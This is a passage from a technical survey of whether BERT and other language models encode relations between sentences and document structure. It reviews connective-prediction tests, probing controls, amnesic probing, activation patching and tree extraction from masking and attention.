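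The test is harsh because several connectives may fit the same gap. "The bank offered her an oven, and she reopened the bakery" is as natural as the version with "so". *GDTB* (2024), which describes a corpus of English texts from many genres with PDTB-style labels, reports that a system for filling in unwritten connectives often missed the annotators' exact word, but 89% of its choices were valid for the relation they had labelled. Always choosing the most frequent connective for the RST relation did almost as well, at 88%, so the figure reflects how interchangeable connectives are more than how good the system is. Pandia and colleagues accept that people would also miss many of the original words, and treat their experiment as preliminary.

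### Thirty pairs of near-identical texts

For a stricter test, they adapted 30 pairs of texts from an experiment with human readers. In one pair, Mr. Brown wants to look for new glasses and shoes. The text continues, "The glasses really are more urgent." The gap comes next, and then Mr. Brown heads for either an optician or a shoe store.

A reader can infer from the second sentence that Mr. Brown will probably see to the glasses first. Opticians sell glasses, so the reader expects him to go to the optician, and "therefore" or "so" fits the gap. If he goes to the shoe store instead, "however" fits. The rest of the wording is the same in both versions. Each shop also matches something on Mr. Brown's list, so the name of the shop doesn't reveal the answer unless the reader connects it with what is urgent.

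The researchers looked at which of five connectives the model considered most probable. They counted "so" and "therefore" as causal, and "however", "instead" and "nevertheless" as concessive, meaning that they signal a denied expectation. ("But" is missing from the scored list, although it appears as a correct answer in their example.)

| Model | Concessive texts | Causal texts | Both texts of a pair |
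|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

BERT-base's 73% on the concessive texts means little by itself, because a model that always answered "however" would get all of them right and all the causal texts wrong, without using any of the information about Mr. Brown. So a pair counts as a success only if the model gets both texts right. BERT-base never managed this, although random guessing would about a quarter of the time.

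BERT-base was right on 22 concessive and 8 causal texts, but never on both texts in a pair. Its 30 right answers therefore came from 30 different pairs, so it chose the same kind of connective for both texts every time. BERT-large changed its answer in only one pair.

ALBERT-xxlarge changed its answer in 10 pairs, and 9 of those changes were correct. Pandia and colleagues describe its score of 0.30 as narrowly above chance, but if the changes had been random, at least 9 out of 10 would be correct only about 1% of the time. Luck could still explain the result, since this is the best of eight models, but ALBERT-xxlarge may well have detected something about the relation in a third of the pairs.

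With only 30 pairs, the standard error for random guessing would be about 8 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish 0.30 from 0.25. But chance is unlikely to explain BERT-base's score of zero, because random guessing would fail all 30 pairs less than once in 5,000 attempts. The zero reflects a fixed preference that changing the shop never overcame.

A fixed preference can also hide a real but smaller effect. Suppose BERT gives "however" five times the probability of "therefore" when Mr. Brown heads for the optician, and twenty times when he heads for the shoe store. Its predictions have moved in the right direction, but it still fails the pair. The published scores record only which connective was more probable, so they can show that the relation had too little influence to change which one that was, but not that it had no influence.

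A wrong prediction also doesn't prove that the vectors lack the information. Koto and colleagues' classifier recovered many missing connectives from BERT's vectors, but it used ordinary text, where wording can help. And 30 pairs are too few to train a classifier that would show whether the vectors contain the information in the case of Mr. Brown.

Pandia and colleagues report no human scores for filling these gaps, but there is good evidence that people track the relation. *On the Persistence of Discourse Predictions* describes an experiment in which a passage led people to expect that a character would get something sweet to eat. After the word "however", they quickly came to expect something savoury.

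### "And", "before" and "after"

Because BERT predicts "and" so readily, Pandia and colleagues also tested how it handles the word's meaning. "Jane got into bed and brushed her teeth" sounds odd because "and" suggests "and then". Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature. The sentence implies that the events happened in that order but doesn't strictly state it, so a speaker can go on to confirm it or take it back.

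The researchers built 160 pairs of texts on this idea. In one pair, Maggie did the paperwork by hand and the company bought new computers. If the text continues with "which is to say" and repeats the two events with a gap between them, the gap should hold "before", which confirms the implied order. If it continues with "in fact", the speaker is correcting that order, and "after" fits better. BERT-base got both texts right in 8% of pairs, and the best model, ALBERT-large, in 20%. These results are weaker evidence than the ones about Mr. Brown, because the sentences are long-winded and the right answers come from linguistic theory and related experiments, so people might not agree on them.

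In a follow-up test, the researchers replaced "and" with "and then" in each text, which made the order of events explicit. Both "after" and "before" should become less likely as a result, because "after" would contradict the stated order and "before" would repeat it. BERT-base's predictions moved in the expected direction in about 1% of cases and BERT-large's in none, whereas guessing would give 50%.

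A model that ignored the change could not score so far below chance. Adding "then" nearly always made "before" more probable in one set of texts and "after" more probable in the other, though the two words have opposite meanings. This is the behavior expected of a model that associates words about time with one another, regardless of the order of events in the text. This result fits the surface-cue view better than the paper's other results do.

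The last experiment tests a preference, so there are no right or wrong answers. Readers' brain responses suggest that people prefer to hear about events in the order they happened, which favours "after" at the start of a sentence ("After the laws changed, Albert ran for mayor") and "before" in the middle. BERT-base preferred "after" at the start in 93% of cases but "before" in the middle in only 45%. It showed both preferences in 38% of pairs, compared with the 25% that the researchers take as chance. But if the two preferences were independent, they would occur together in about 42% of pairs, so there is no sign here that BERT tracks the order of events.

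### From one sentence to the next

Besides connectives, missing words can test whether a model relates two sentences. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used 34 two-sentence texts from a study of brain responses, each with its last word missing. In one, a man complains that he can't get the red colour off his face after a woman kissed him, and in the second sentence he asks her to stop wearing something. The second sentence alone would allow almost anything a person can wear, but together with the first it points to lipstick. On average, 74% of people gave the expected word for these texts.

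BERT-large's top prediction was the expected word in 35% of the texts, and BERT-base's was in 24%. For both models, the expected word was among the top five predictions in 53% of the texts. Ettinger then checked what these successes depended on.

| Text given to BERT-base | Expected word in top five |
|---|---|
| Both sentences intact | 52.9% |
| Words of the first sentence in random order | 36.1% |
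| Only the last two words of the second sentence before the gap | 35.3% |
| Both changes | 22.1% |

Each change clearly lowered BERT's performance, so BERT was using more than isolated words. But it still succeeded on about two-thirds of the texts it had originally gotten right when the first sentence was gibberish. Many of those texts contain a word that gives away the answer, such as "touchdown" for "football" or "checkmate" for "chess".

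When the text had no surface cue to the answer, BERT often completed the second sentence as if the first weren't there. In one text, Pablo wants to cut lumber for shelves and asks his neighbour if he can borrow something of hers. BERT-large's top five predictions were "car", "house", "room", "truck" and "apartment". In another, snow has blocked the drive and Albert's father hands him something when he wakes up. The predictions included "note", "letter" and "gun".

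These failures are only indirect evidence about relations between sentences. Predicting "saw" requires recognising that the request serves Pablo's plan and knowing what people cut lumber with, and a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing. When Ettinger compared the expected word only with two unsuitable ones, such as "mascara" and "bracelet" for the text about the kiss, BERT-large gave the expected word a higher probability in 79% of texts, but the difference exceeded 0.01 in only 59%.

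The paper is better known for its finding on negation. Given "A robin is not a ___", BERT always gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree". That test and another, on who did what to whom, use only single sentences, so neither bears directly on discourse. They are still relevant here because what happened to them later shows how far small test sets can mislead.

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) expanded the negation test from 18 pairs of sentences to about 750, in two versions. BERT-base's accuracy on the positive sentences fell from 100% to between 55% and 58%. Adding "not" changed its first choice in 36% or 54% of pairs, depending on the version, up from 17%. The small set had overstated BERT's accuracy on positive sentences and understated how often it responds to "not". The paper did not expand the set of 34 two-sentence texts, where a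 score of 53% has a standard error of almost 9 points.

### Training on scrambled sentences

If BERT-type models depend mainly on which words occur together, they should be able to learn most of what they know from text with the words out of order. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this on the base version of RoBERTa in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They shuffled the words within every sentence of the training text so that none stayed in its original place, then fine-tuned the model on normal text for several standard tasks.

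On tasks scored by accuracy, the scrambled model averaged only 3.3 points below one trained normally. The task closest to discourse is MNLI, in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The normal model scored 86.1% and the scrambled one 82.6%. A third model, trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, scored 71.9%. Its training text gave no information about which words belong together in a sentence, and this seems to account for most of the difference between it and the normal model.

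These figures are weaker evidence about relations between sentences than they first appear. MNLI tests whether one statement follows logically from another, which is different from whether it explains or contrasts with the other. Sinha and colleagues scrambled the words inside sentences but kept the sentences in order, so the model could still learn what kind of sentence tends to come next. It could also learn about word order during fine-tuning. When the researchers scrambled the fine-tuning text too, models could still score above 80% on MNLI, partly because the choice of words in the task gives away many of the answers.

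One of their smaller tests is closer to discourse. A classifier uses the frozen vector of a sentence made of two joined clauses to predict whether the clauses have been swapped. It was right 70.9% of the time with the normal model, 57.0% with the scrambled model, and 56.3% with the model trained on random words. Information about which words go together therefore helped little in detecting swapped clauses.

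Scrambling also left some information about word order in the training text. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a simple classifier on 2,000 pairs of words to judge from a model's vectors which of the two came first in a normal sentence. It was right 82% of the time with the model trained on normal text and 66% with the one trained on scrambled text. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a word like "flightless" stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from this that neighbouring positions matter.

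Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks. The scrambled model lost 8.1 points on average on tasks that depend closely on context, such as deciding whom "he" refers to in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." It lost only 1.75 points on average across two other tasks, one of which, COPA, involves choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. Apparently, a model that sees no normal sentences until fine-tuning can match causes with effects nearly as well as one pretrained on normal text.

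### Later tests with larger models

Later work on connectives has mostly used decoder models, and some of it counts against the sceptics. Cong, Chersoni and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Discourse Connectives on Transformer Surprisal*, kept the connective in the text and measured its effect on a later word. In their example, Liz either aces or fails a test, then goes home and celebrates. The measure is surprisal,

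surprisal(w) = −log p(w | the preceding words),

which is high when a model finds a word unexpected. Without a connective, "celebrated" should be more surprising if Liz has failed. With "even so" in front of the last sentence, it should be more surprising if she has aced the test.

All three models got the version without a connective right. With "even so", only the largest model, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters), showed a significant reversal. Its surprisal was 0.54 higher when Liz had aced the test, much smaller than the 2.14 difference in the other direction without the connective. With "however", all three models showed the reversal, including one with 82 million parameters, fewer than BERT-base. (Cong and colleagues stress that "however" had no significant overall effect on surprisal.) An association between failing and celebrating can't explain a reversal, because the same two events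 appear with and without the connective. This test also measures shifts in probability, which the scoring of the Mr. Brown pairs leaves out.

The effect does not hold up well in other languages. Britton, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans*, adapted the stories for Italian and Chinese versions of GPT-2. The Italian model responded to neither connectives nor plausibility, while the Chinese model responded to both but had trouble with the reversal. They suspect the main reason is that many of the critical words were missing from the models' vocabularies.

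Surface cues affect people too. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports experiments with Dutch texts in which a word did not fit the discourse but matched an earlier word. The match lowered the models' surprisal at the later word, and human readers also read it faster. At least in people, then, being influenced by related words is compatible with understanding the text.

The strongest recent support for the sceptics comes from a test with invented words. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) gave 17 decoder models sentences such as "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" and asked whether wugs are leafy vegetables. They must be, or there would be no reason for "although". The model has no prior knowledge of wugs, so it has to rely on the connective and the rest of the sentence.

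Every model performed at about chance on concessive connectives like this one. On causal connectives such as "because", 13 of the 17 models scored at least 5 points above chance. Size made no clear difference. A model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did best on the other relations but still did poorly on concession. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the result may not apply to the best current systems.

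When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", scores went up, and larger models now did better than smaller ones. The models could answer that mangos are fruits without using the sentence.

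## What a successful probe does and does not show

A classifier can name most RST relations from BERT's vectors, yet BERT-base chose the same kind of connective for both versions of the text about Mr. Brown's errands and of each similar text. Both results can be right. A probe's score depends partly on the encoder, partly on what the classifier learns during its own training, and partly on how easily the answers can be guessed from cues in the test. Even when the score does come from the encoder, it doesn't show whether the encoder uses the information.

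### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without the encoder's help. They train the same probe twice, once on the real task and once on a control task with random labels. Their main example is naming parts of speech. In Mara's story, the right label for "bank" is "noun". In the control task, a random draw might make "bank" a preposition and "oven" a verb, and the words keep those labels wherever they occur. No encoder can have learned such labels from ordinary text, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

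selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for vectors from the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible labels.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes tag parts of speech almost equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise meaningless labels for most of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers tagging accuracy but makes memorising much harder.

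Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on the real task, but the linear probe was 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because it makes the identity of each word easier to read.

Chen and colleagues' classifier for foreign sentences had 2,000 hidden units, so it is an obvious candidate for a control task. However, the control task for words can't be applied directly to passages, because it relies on words recurring and a passage usually appears only once. If every passage had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new passages better than chance, and selectivity would only measure how far the real score is above chance. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs and that the probe might use, such as the first word of the second sentence.

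*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes this kind of adaptation for decoder models. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it. A discourse study could likewise shuffle relation labels among pairs that share an opening word.

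Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, while a control task always gives it the same label. A lookup table is the best solution to such a task, so the task is a poor imitation of language. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since memory is part of knowing a language. This second objection has less force for discourse. People may have memorised that "because" marks a cause, but they can't have memorised how two sentences they have never seen are related.

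*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports another difficulty. Its probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors hold no information about the control task when its labels are random, since the vectors identify the word and the word determines the label. Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, still presents them as a baseline for probes.

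### What the text already contains

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that there is no real difference between finding information in the vectors and learning the task. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vectors R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vectors are known. An encoder computes its vectors from the text S, and a computation can lose information about the label but can't add any. So the information the vectors contain about the label, I(T; R), can't exceed the information the text contains about it, I(T; S). According to Pimentel and colleagues, the two are equal, because two different texts will practically never produce identical vectors. In principle, someone could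 recover the exact words from the vectors.

Because BERT gives different texts different vectors, its vectors for "The bank turned her down. But it offered her a used oven on lease" contain exactly as much information about the contrast as the two sentences do. The same is true of almost any network that keeps different texts apart, even an untrained one. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. A real probe gives only a lower limit on the information, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the strongest one available. Hewitt and Liang instead prefer probes that cannot memorise much.

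Their own experiments show the limits of this argument. They compared multilingual BERT with FastText's fixed word vectors on parts of speech in 11 languages. BERT did worse in six, though the gap in one was negligible. That would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's vectors also identify the word and so contain whatever FastText's do. The information was evidently harder to extract from BERT's vectors with the training data available. BERT did better on the grammatical links between English words, where context matters more, leaving 0.45 of 4.48 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1.00 for FastText.

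In practice, then, a probe measures how easily it can extract information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading but say that researchers need to define ease more rigorously. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) defines it by the length of the message needed to send the relation labels for thousands of sentence pairs to someone who already has the vectors. The message has to include the probe and corrections for its mistakes. If the vectors mark relations clearly, a simple probe is enough and the message is short. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels makes the message long, so its accuracy does not improve its score.

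Ease of extraction also matters for judging texts. A metric that compares vectors with a simple formula does not benefit from information that only a huge classifier could recover. When a text is longer than the context window, the vectors no longer contain the same information as the text, because the encoder never processes the rest.

### Which controls the discourse studies used

The table shows the controls described in the main text of the three studies behind most of the evidence that BERT encodes relations.

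| Control | Chen and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Koto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | no | yes | no |
| Untrained network | no | no | no |
| Context-free input | one task, with another encoder | GloVe and FastText word vectors | no |
| Control task | no | no | no |
| Chain baseline | no | no | no |
| Human readers | one reader, on three tasks | no | no |

The lack of a chain baseline matters little here, because none of these probes has to predict which units belong together. The lack of an untrained network for comparison is more serious. Such a network has BERT's design but random parameters, so it mixes information between words without having learned anything about language. Zhu and colleagues found that BERT outperforms fixed word vectors, which shows that context helps. But an untrained network with BERT's position vectors would also supply some information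 about context and word order, and nobody knows how much of BERT's advantage it would share.

Koto and colleagues report the highest scores but none of these controls. Their comparison of layers partly makes up for this, but it can't show what the classifier learned from its 16,903 labelled pairs of units.

Koto and colleagues' task of choosing between two story endings, on which ELECTRA reached 0.89, also illustrates how test data can inflate a score. They used the first version of this test because the answers to the second were not public, though they acknowledge that the second has less bias in its endings. A simple control would be to show the probe the endings without the story. Any accuracy above 50% would then come from the endings alone.

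Some random vectors are better controls than others. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), which probes BERT for time, space, causality and character in fiction, compares BERT's vectors with random numbers that have the same spread. These numbers contain no linguistic information, not even which word they stand for. If a probe does better with BERT's vectors than with these numbers, BERT's vectors contain something relevant, but that could be only the identity of a word such as "because". The random vectors in the study by Zhu and colleagues are a stricter control because they do identify the word.

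Pandia and colleagues and Ettinger use masked-word tests, which don't involve training a classifier and so need no control for what one might learn. However, surface cues in the test data can still inflate the scores.

### Human disagreement and a score of 60%

Zhu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 65.8% for people labelling relations, on a task that the computer scientist Daniel Marcu introduced in 2000. BERT-large's best score in the tests by Koto and colleagues was higher, at 0.68, but the two figures may not come from comparable tasks. The classifier also had the advantage of learning the annotators' habits from thousands of their decisions.

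A model could score higher than 65.8%, the rate at which two annotators agree. Suppose each annotator chooses the best label with probability p, and two annotators rarely make the same mistake. They will agree about p² of the time. If p² is 0.658, p is 0.81, so a model that always chose the best label would match an annotator's labels about 81% of the time. This is a rough estimate, since some relations are harder than others and people may share mistakes. But it shows that a model can exceed the agreement between people without reading better than they do.

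A probe that scored 60% on the 18 RST relations would have a standard error of about one point, since the English test set has 2,308 pairs. Always choosing the most common label, elaboration, would score 37%, so the probe would beat this simplest baseline by 23 points. That is about four-fifths of the distance from the baseline to the human figure, but only about half of the distance to 81%. RoBERTa's first layer already scores 55%, so the deeper layers may account for as little as five of those 23 points.

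The mix of labels makes the score still harder to interpret. Koto and colleagues report that 37% of the relations are elaborations and 14% are attributions, which link a statement to its source and often contain a giveaway such as "said" or "according to". Another 7% are "same-unit" links, which join the two parts of an interrupted clause. A probe that recognised these three labels perfectly and got every other relation wrong would score 58%. Cause makes up only 3% of the labels and contrast 5%. Koto and colleagues don't break their scores down by relation, so a probe that scores about 60% could be good or very poor at recognising cause and contrast.

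The same 60% would be a poor score in the search for foreign sentences, where guessing gives 50% and the one human reader scored 87%.

### Whether the model uses the information

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with the base version of BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's 768-number vectors. The classifier relied on certain directions in the vector space, and the researchers set the vectors' components along those directions to zero. They then trained a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Finally, they passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction step.

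Any damage to the vectors might hurt the predictions, so they also remove the same number of random directions. The table gives results for text without masks, where BERT gets 94% of the words right before any directions are removed.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
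| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can find the starts of phrases quite well, but removing that information doesn't hurt word prediction at all. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues note that the model may have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, but the probe's score doesn't show whether it did. Similarly, BERT's vectors could contain enough information for a classifier to recognise a contrast between sentences, while BERT's prediction of the connective depends on something else.

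When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting conjunctions from 78% to 4%. In one sentence, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and". BERT needs to know what class of word belongs in a gap before it can supply a connective, but this doesn't show that it chooses between "and" and "but" by working out how the clauses are related.

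The method can remove too much. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. Removing information about grammatical links between words took 779 projections, more than there are numbers in a vector, and word prediction accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing random directions instead lowered it to 4.7%. The random control lowered accuracy more than the real removal in two of the three experiments, so those two results can't show that BERT used the property.

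Two newer removal methods need far fewer directions. One, mean projection, calculates the directions from the average vector for each label. It removed broad parts of speech with 12 directions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.9%, while removing 12 random directions had almost no effect. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but the drop is much smaller than the original 32 points. Both methods leave behind any information that a linear classifier cannot find, and they may also remove other information that is correlated with the property.

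None of these experiments removes a discourse relation. Recent causal studies of discourse use another method, activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, applied it to sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and the version with "yet" and "unable". The models had to choose between "able" and "unable". If D is the difference between the model's scores for the two words, the effect of copying a value is

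(D after copying − D in the original run) / (D in the other run − D in the original run).

A result of 0 means the copied value changes nothing, and 1 means it changes the answer as much as replacing the whole sentence would.

In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, copying values at "so" or "yet" could change the answer in the early and middle layers, but not in the later ones, because by then the decision had reached the last word of the input. The sentences also included cases like "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team", where "so" goes with "unable". The model had to combine the connective with the sense of the verb, though it may not have needed much more. The test had only 30 examples.

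In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) studied how GPT-2 medium handles 13 PDTB relations. After "Bob is hungry", for example, the model should follow "so" with Bob going to the canteen and "but" with the canteen being closed. They looked for the connections inside the model that make it switch between such endings. About 200 of them restored roughly 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending, while 200 random connections restored almost none. Connections from an unrelated task, predicting which person a sentence will name next, restored only about half.

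This is good evidence that a decoder model can have parts that respond to discourse connectives. But Miao and Kan first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the task, so some of what they found may result from that training. Both studies also supply the connective, so they test whether a model responds to "but", not whether it can recognise a contrast without it. There appears to be no comparable test of BERT or another encoder, so it remains unknown whether encoders use the information about relations that probes extract from their vectors.

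## Whether BERT represents the structure of a whole document

A classifier that labels RST relations is given two stretches of text that an analyst has already joined. If BERT represents the structure of a whole document, its internal values should also show which stretches belong together, including some that are far apart. Two studies have looked for this structure without training a classifier, which could have learned the structure itself. They build trees from BERT's response to masking or from its attention weights, and compare them with an analyst's trees.

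Both studies use dependency trees, which are simpler than the trees of RST. One unit is the root, and every other unit attaches to a single unit, its head, which carries the more essential information. Here is a shortened version of Mara's story with four units:

> (1) Mara closed her bakery in March. (2) She could not bake, (3) because the oven had cracked. (4) She reopened the bakery in May.

Unit 2 attaches to unit 1 because it gives the cause of unit 1, and unit 3 attaches to unit 2 because it gives the cause of unit 2. Unit 4 also attaches to unit 1, because the reopening follows the closing in time. The chain baseline, which here attaches every unit to the one before it, gets units 2 and 3 right and unit 4 wrong, so it scores two out of three.

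### From hidden units to a tree

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured the effect of one unit on another by hiding them. To find the effect of unit j on unit i, they replace every token of unit i with a mask token, run BERT, and average the vectors at the masked positions. Then they mask unit j as well and run BERT again. The impact of j on i is the distance between the two averages:

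f(i, j) = ‖hᵢ(text without i) − hᵢ(text without i and j)‖.

Unit i is hidden both times, so its vector has to come from the surrounding text. If the vector for "She could not bake" changes a lot when the unit about the cracked oven is also hidden, BERT was using that unit to predict the hidden text.

Repeating this for every pair gives an impact matrix. The numbers below are invented. Each row represents the unit whose vector changes, and each column represents the other hidden unit.

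| | 1 hidden | 2 hidden | 3 hidden | 4 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | – | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 6 | – | 7 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 3 | 8 | – | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | – |

An algorithm looks for the tree whose links have the highest total. Attaching each unit to the unit that affects it most would fail here, because units 2 and 3 would attach to each other and form a loop. The highest-scoring tree, which is also the analyst's, has unit 1 as its root. It attaches unit 2 to unit 1 (6), unit 3 to unit 2 (8) and unit 4 to unit 1 (6), for a total of 20. No tree with another root totals more than 19.

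If we swap the 6 and the 3 in the last row, unit 4 depends most on the unit just before it, and the best tree is the chain. A matrix can reveal more than a chain only if some distant units have more effect than neighbouring ones.

Wu and colleagues used two standard algorithms for this step. Eisner's algorithm builds the best trees for short stretches of text and combines them into larger ones, without allowing links to cross. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm starts from each unit's strongest link and then breaks up any loops, and its links can cross.

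### Trees for scientific abstracts

They tested the base version of BERT on the corpus of computational linguistics abstracts described in *SciDTB* (Yang and Li, 2018). Trained annotators had drawn a dependency tree for each abstract. The table gives the percentage of units attached to the right head, first overall and then by the number of units between a unit and its true head.

| | All | None between | One | Two | Five |
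|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attach to the previous unit (left chain) | 41.5 | 79.5 | – | – | – |
| Attach to the next unit (right chain) | 10.7 | 20.5 | – | – | – |
| Untrained BERT | 6.3 | 20.4 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| BERT, Eisner | 34.2 | 61.6 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| BERT, Chu-Liu-Edmonds | 34.4 | 63.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT is aware of a document's structure because it beats the untrained network by 28 points. (The untrained network's figures are inconsistent, since 20.4% on neighbours alone would bring its total to over 10%, though the gap would still be large.) However, the left chain beats BERT by 7 points, and a model could get most of the way from the untrained network's 6% to the left chain's 41% just by learning that text depends on what comes right before it. The comparison with an untrained network shows that training matters, but gives little evidence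 of whether BERT learned anything about discourse.

BERT's accuracy by distance is stronger evidence against the view that it represents whole documents. The two chain scores imply that about 52% of the links in this test join neighbours. On that basis, roughly 95% of the correct links in BERT's trees joined neighbours. An abstract in the corpus has about 13 units, so picking a head at random from the other 12 would succeed about 8% of the time. BERT did no better than that when one or two units separated the linked pair. Its accuracy of 12.8% at a distance of five is somewhat higher, but only one of the two algorithms achieved it, and few links are that long.

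Abstracts of this length fit easily into BERT's context window, so BERT could process each one whole. They are also an easy case because they are usually a single passage with a clear logic, which is partly why Yang and Li chose them. Yang and Li thought the relations between paragraphs in long news articles were too loose for labels to mean much.

A parser trained on labelled trees does much better. Yang and Li tested three. The weakest scored 57.6%, which is the figure Wu and colleagues cite, and the other two reached 70.2%. *Biaffine Discourse Dependency Parsing* (Fu, 2022) later reached 72.9% using a recurrent network with fixed word vectors, so a parser doesn't need BERT to find much of this structure. Two human annotators agree on about 80% of the heads.

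### Is the method too weak?

The paper's reviewers also found these results underwhelming. Wu and colleagues reply that their score is a lower bound. BERT was not trained to produce the kind of tree linguists prefer, so it may organise a text in another, equally valid way, and a better extraction method might find a closer match.

Wu and colleagues' tests on grammar, which used the same method to link the words within a sentence, give some support for this. BERT's trees matched the linguists' heads for 41.7% of words, compared with 35.0% for the better chain. When they ignored the direction of each link, BERT's lead grew from 7 points to 12, because BERT had often linked the right two words but made the other one the head. In "on Sunday", for instance, it chose "on" over "Sunday", which some linguists would accept. The same could be true of clauses, but they don't report a score that ignores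 direction for the abstracts, where the chain would rise to about 52% on that measure.

They also argue that the structure BERT produces is useful even where it differs from the structure linguists assign. They gave trees built from BERT to a program that judges what a reviewer thinks of each aspect of a laptop or restaurant. The program did about as well with these trees as with trees from a trained grammatical parser. However, these trees linked words within sentences, and the researchers did not run a similar test on the document trees.

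The grammar results make it harder to blame the method for the failure on abstracts, since the method can beat a chain when BERT has learned enough of the structure. But hiding a clause changes the input much more than hiding a word. BERT learned to fill in tokens scattered through a text, and it may respond oddly when two whole clauses are missing. This unnatural input might partly explain why accuracy falls from over 60% to under 10% as soon as one unit comes in between. Differences in word order or direction can't explain that drop.

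### Trees from attention weights

*Towards Understanding Large-Scale Discourse Structures in Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Huber and Carenini, 2022) leaves the text intact and builds discourse trees from BERT's attention weights. Each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads has its own set of weights, so each document has 144 possible trees. Analysing documents longer than 512 tokens takes four steps.

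1. They slide a window of 512 tokens along the document, one token at a time, and run BERT on each position. A document of 700 tokens gives 700 − 512 + 1 = 189 windows.
2. For every pair of tokens, they add up the weights from all the windows that contain both and divide by the number of those windows. In the 700-token document, the weight between tokens 300 and 310 is an average over all 189 windows, while the weight between tokens 1 and 10 comes from just one.
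3. They average the weights between the tokens of each pair of EDUs, which gives a matrix like the one for Mara's story.
4. They turn the matrix into trees. Eisner's algorithm gives a dependency tree. For a tree of nested groups, as in RST, they use an algorithm called CKY, which tries every way of splitting a stretch of text in two. It prefers splits whose halves are themselves well connected and have high weights between them, and it works up from pairs of units to the whole document.

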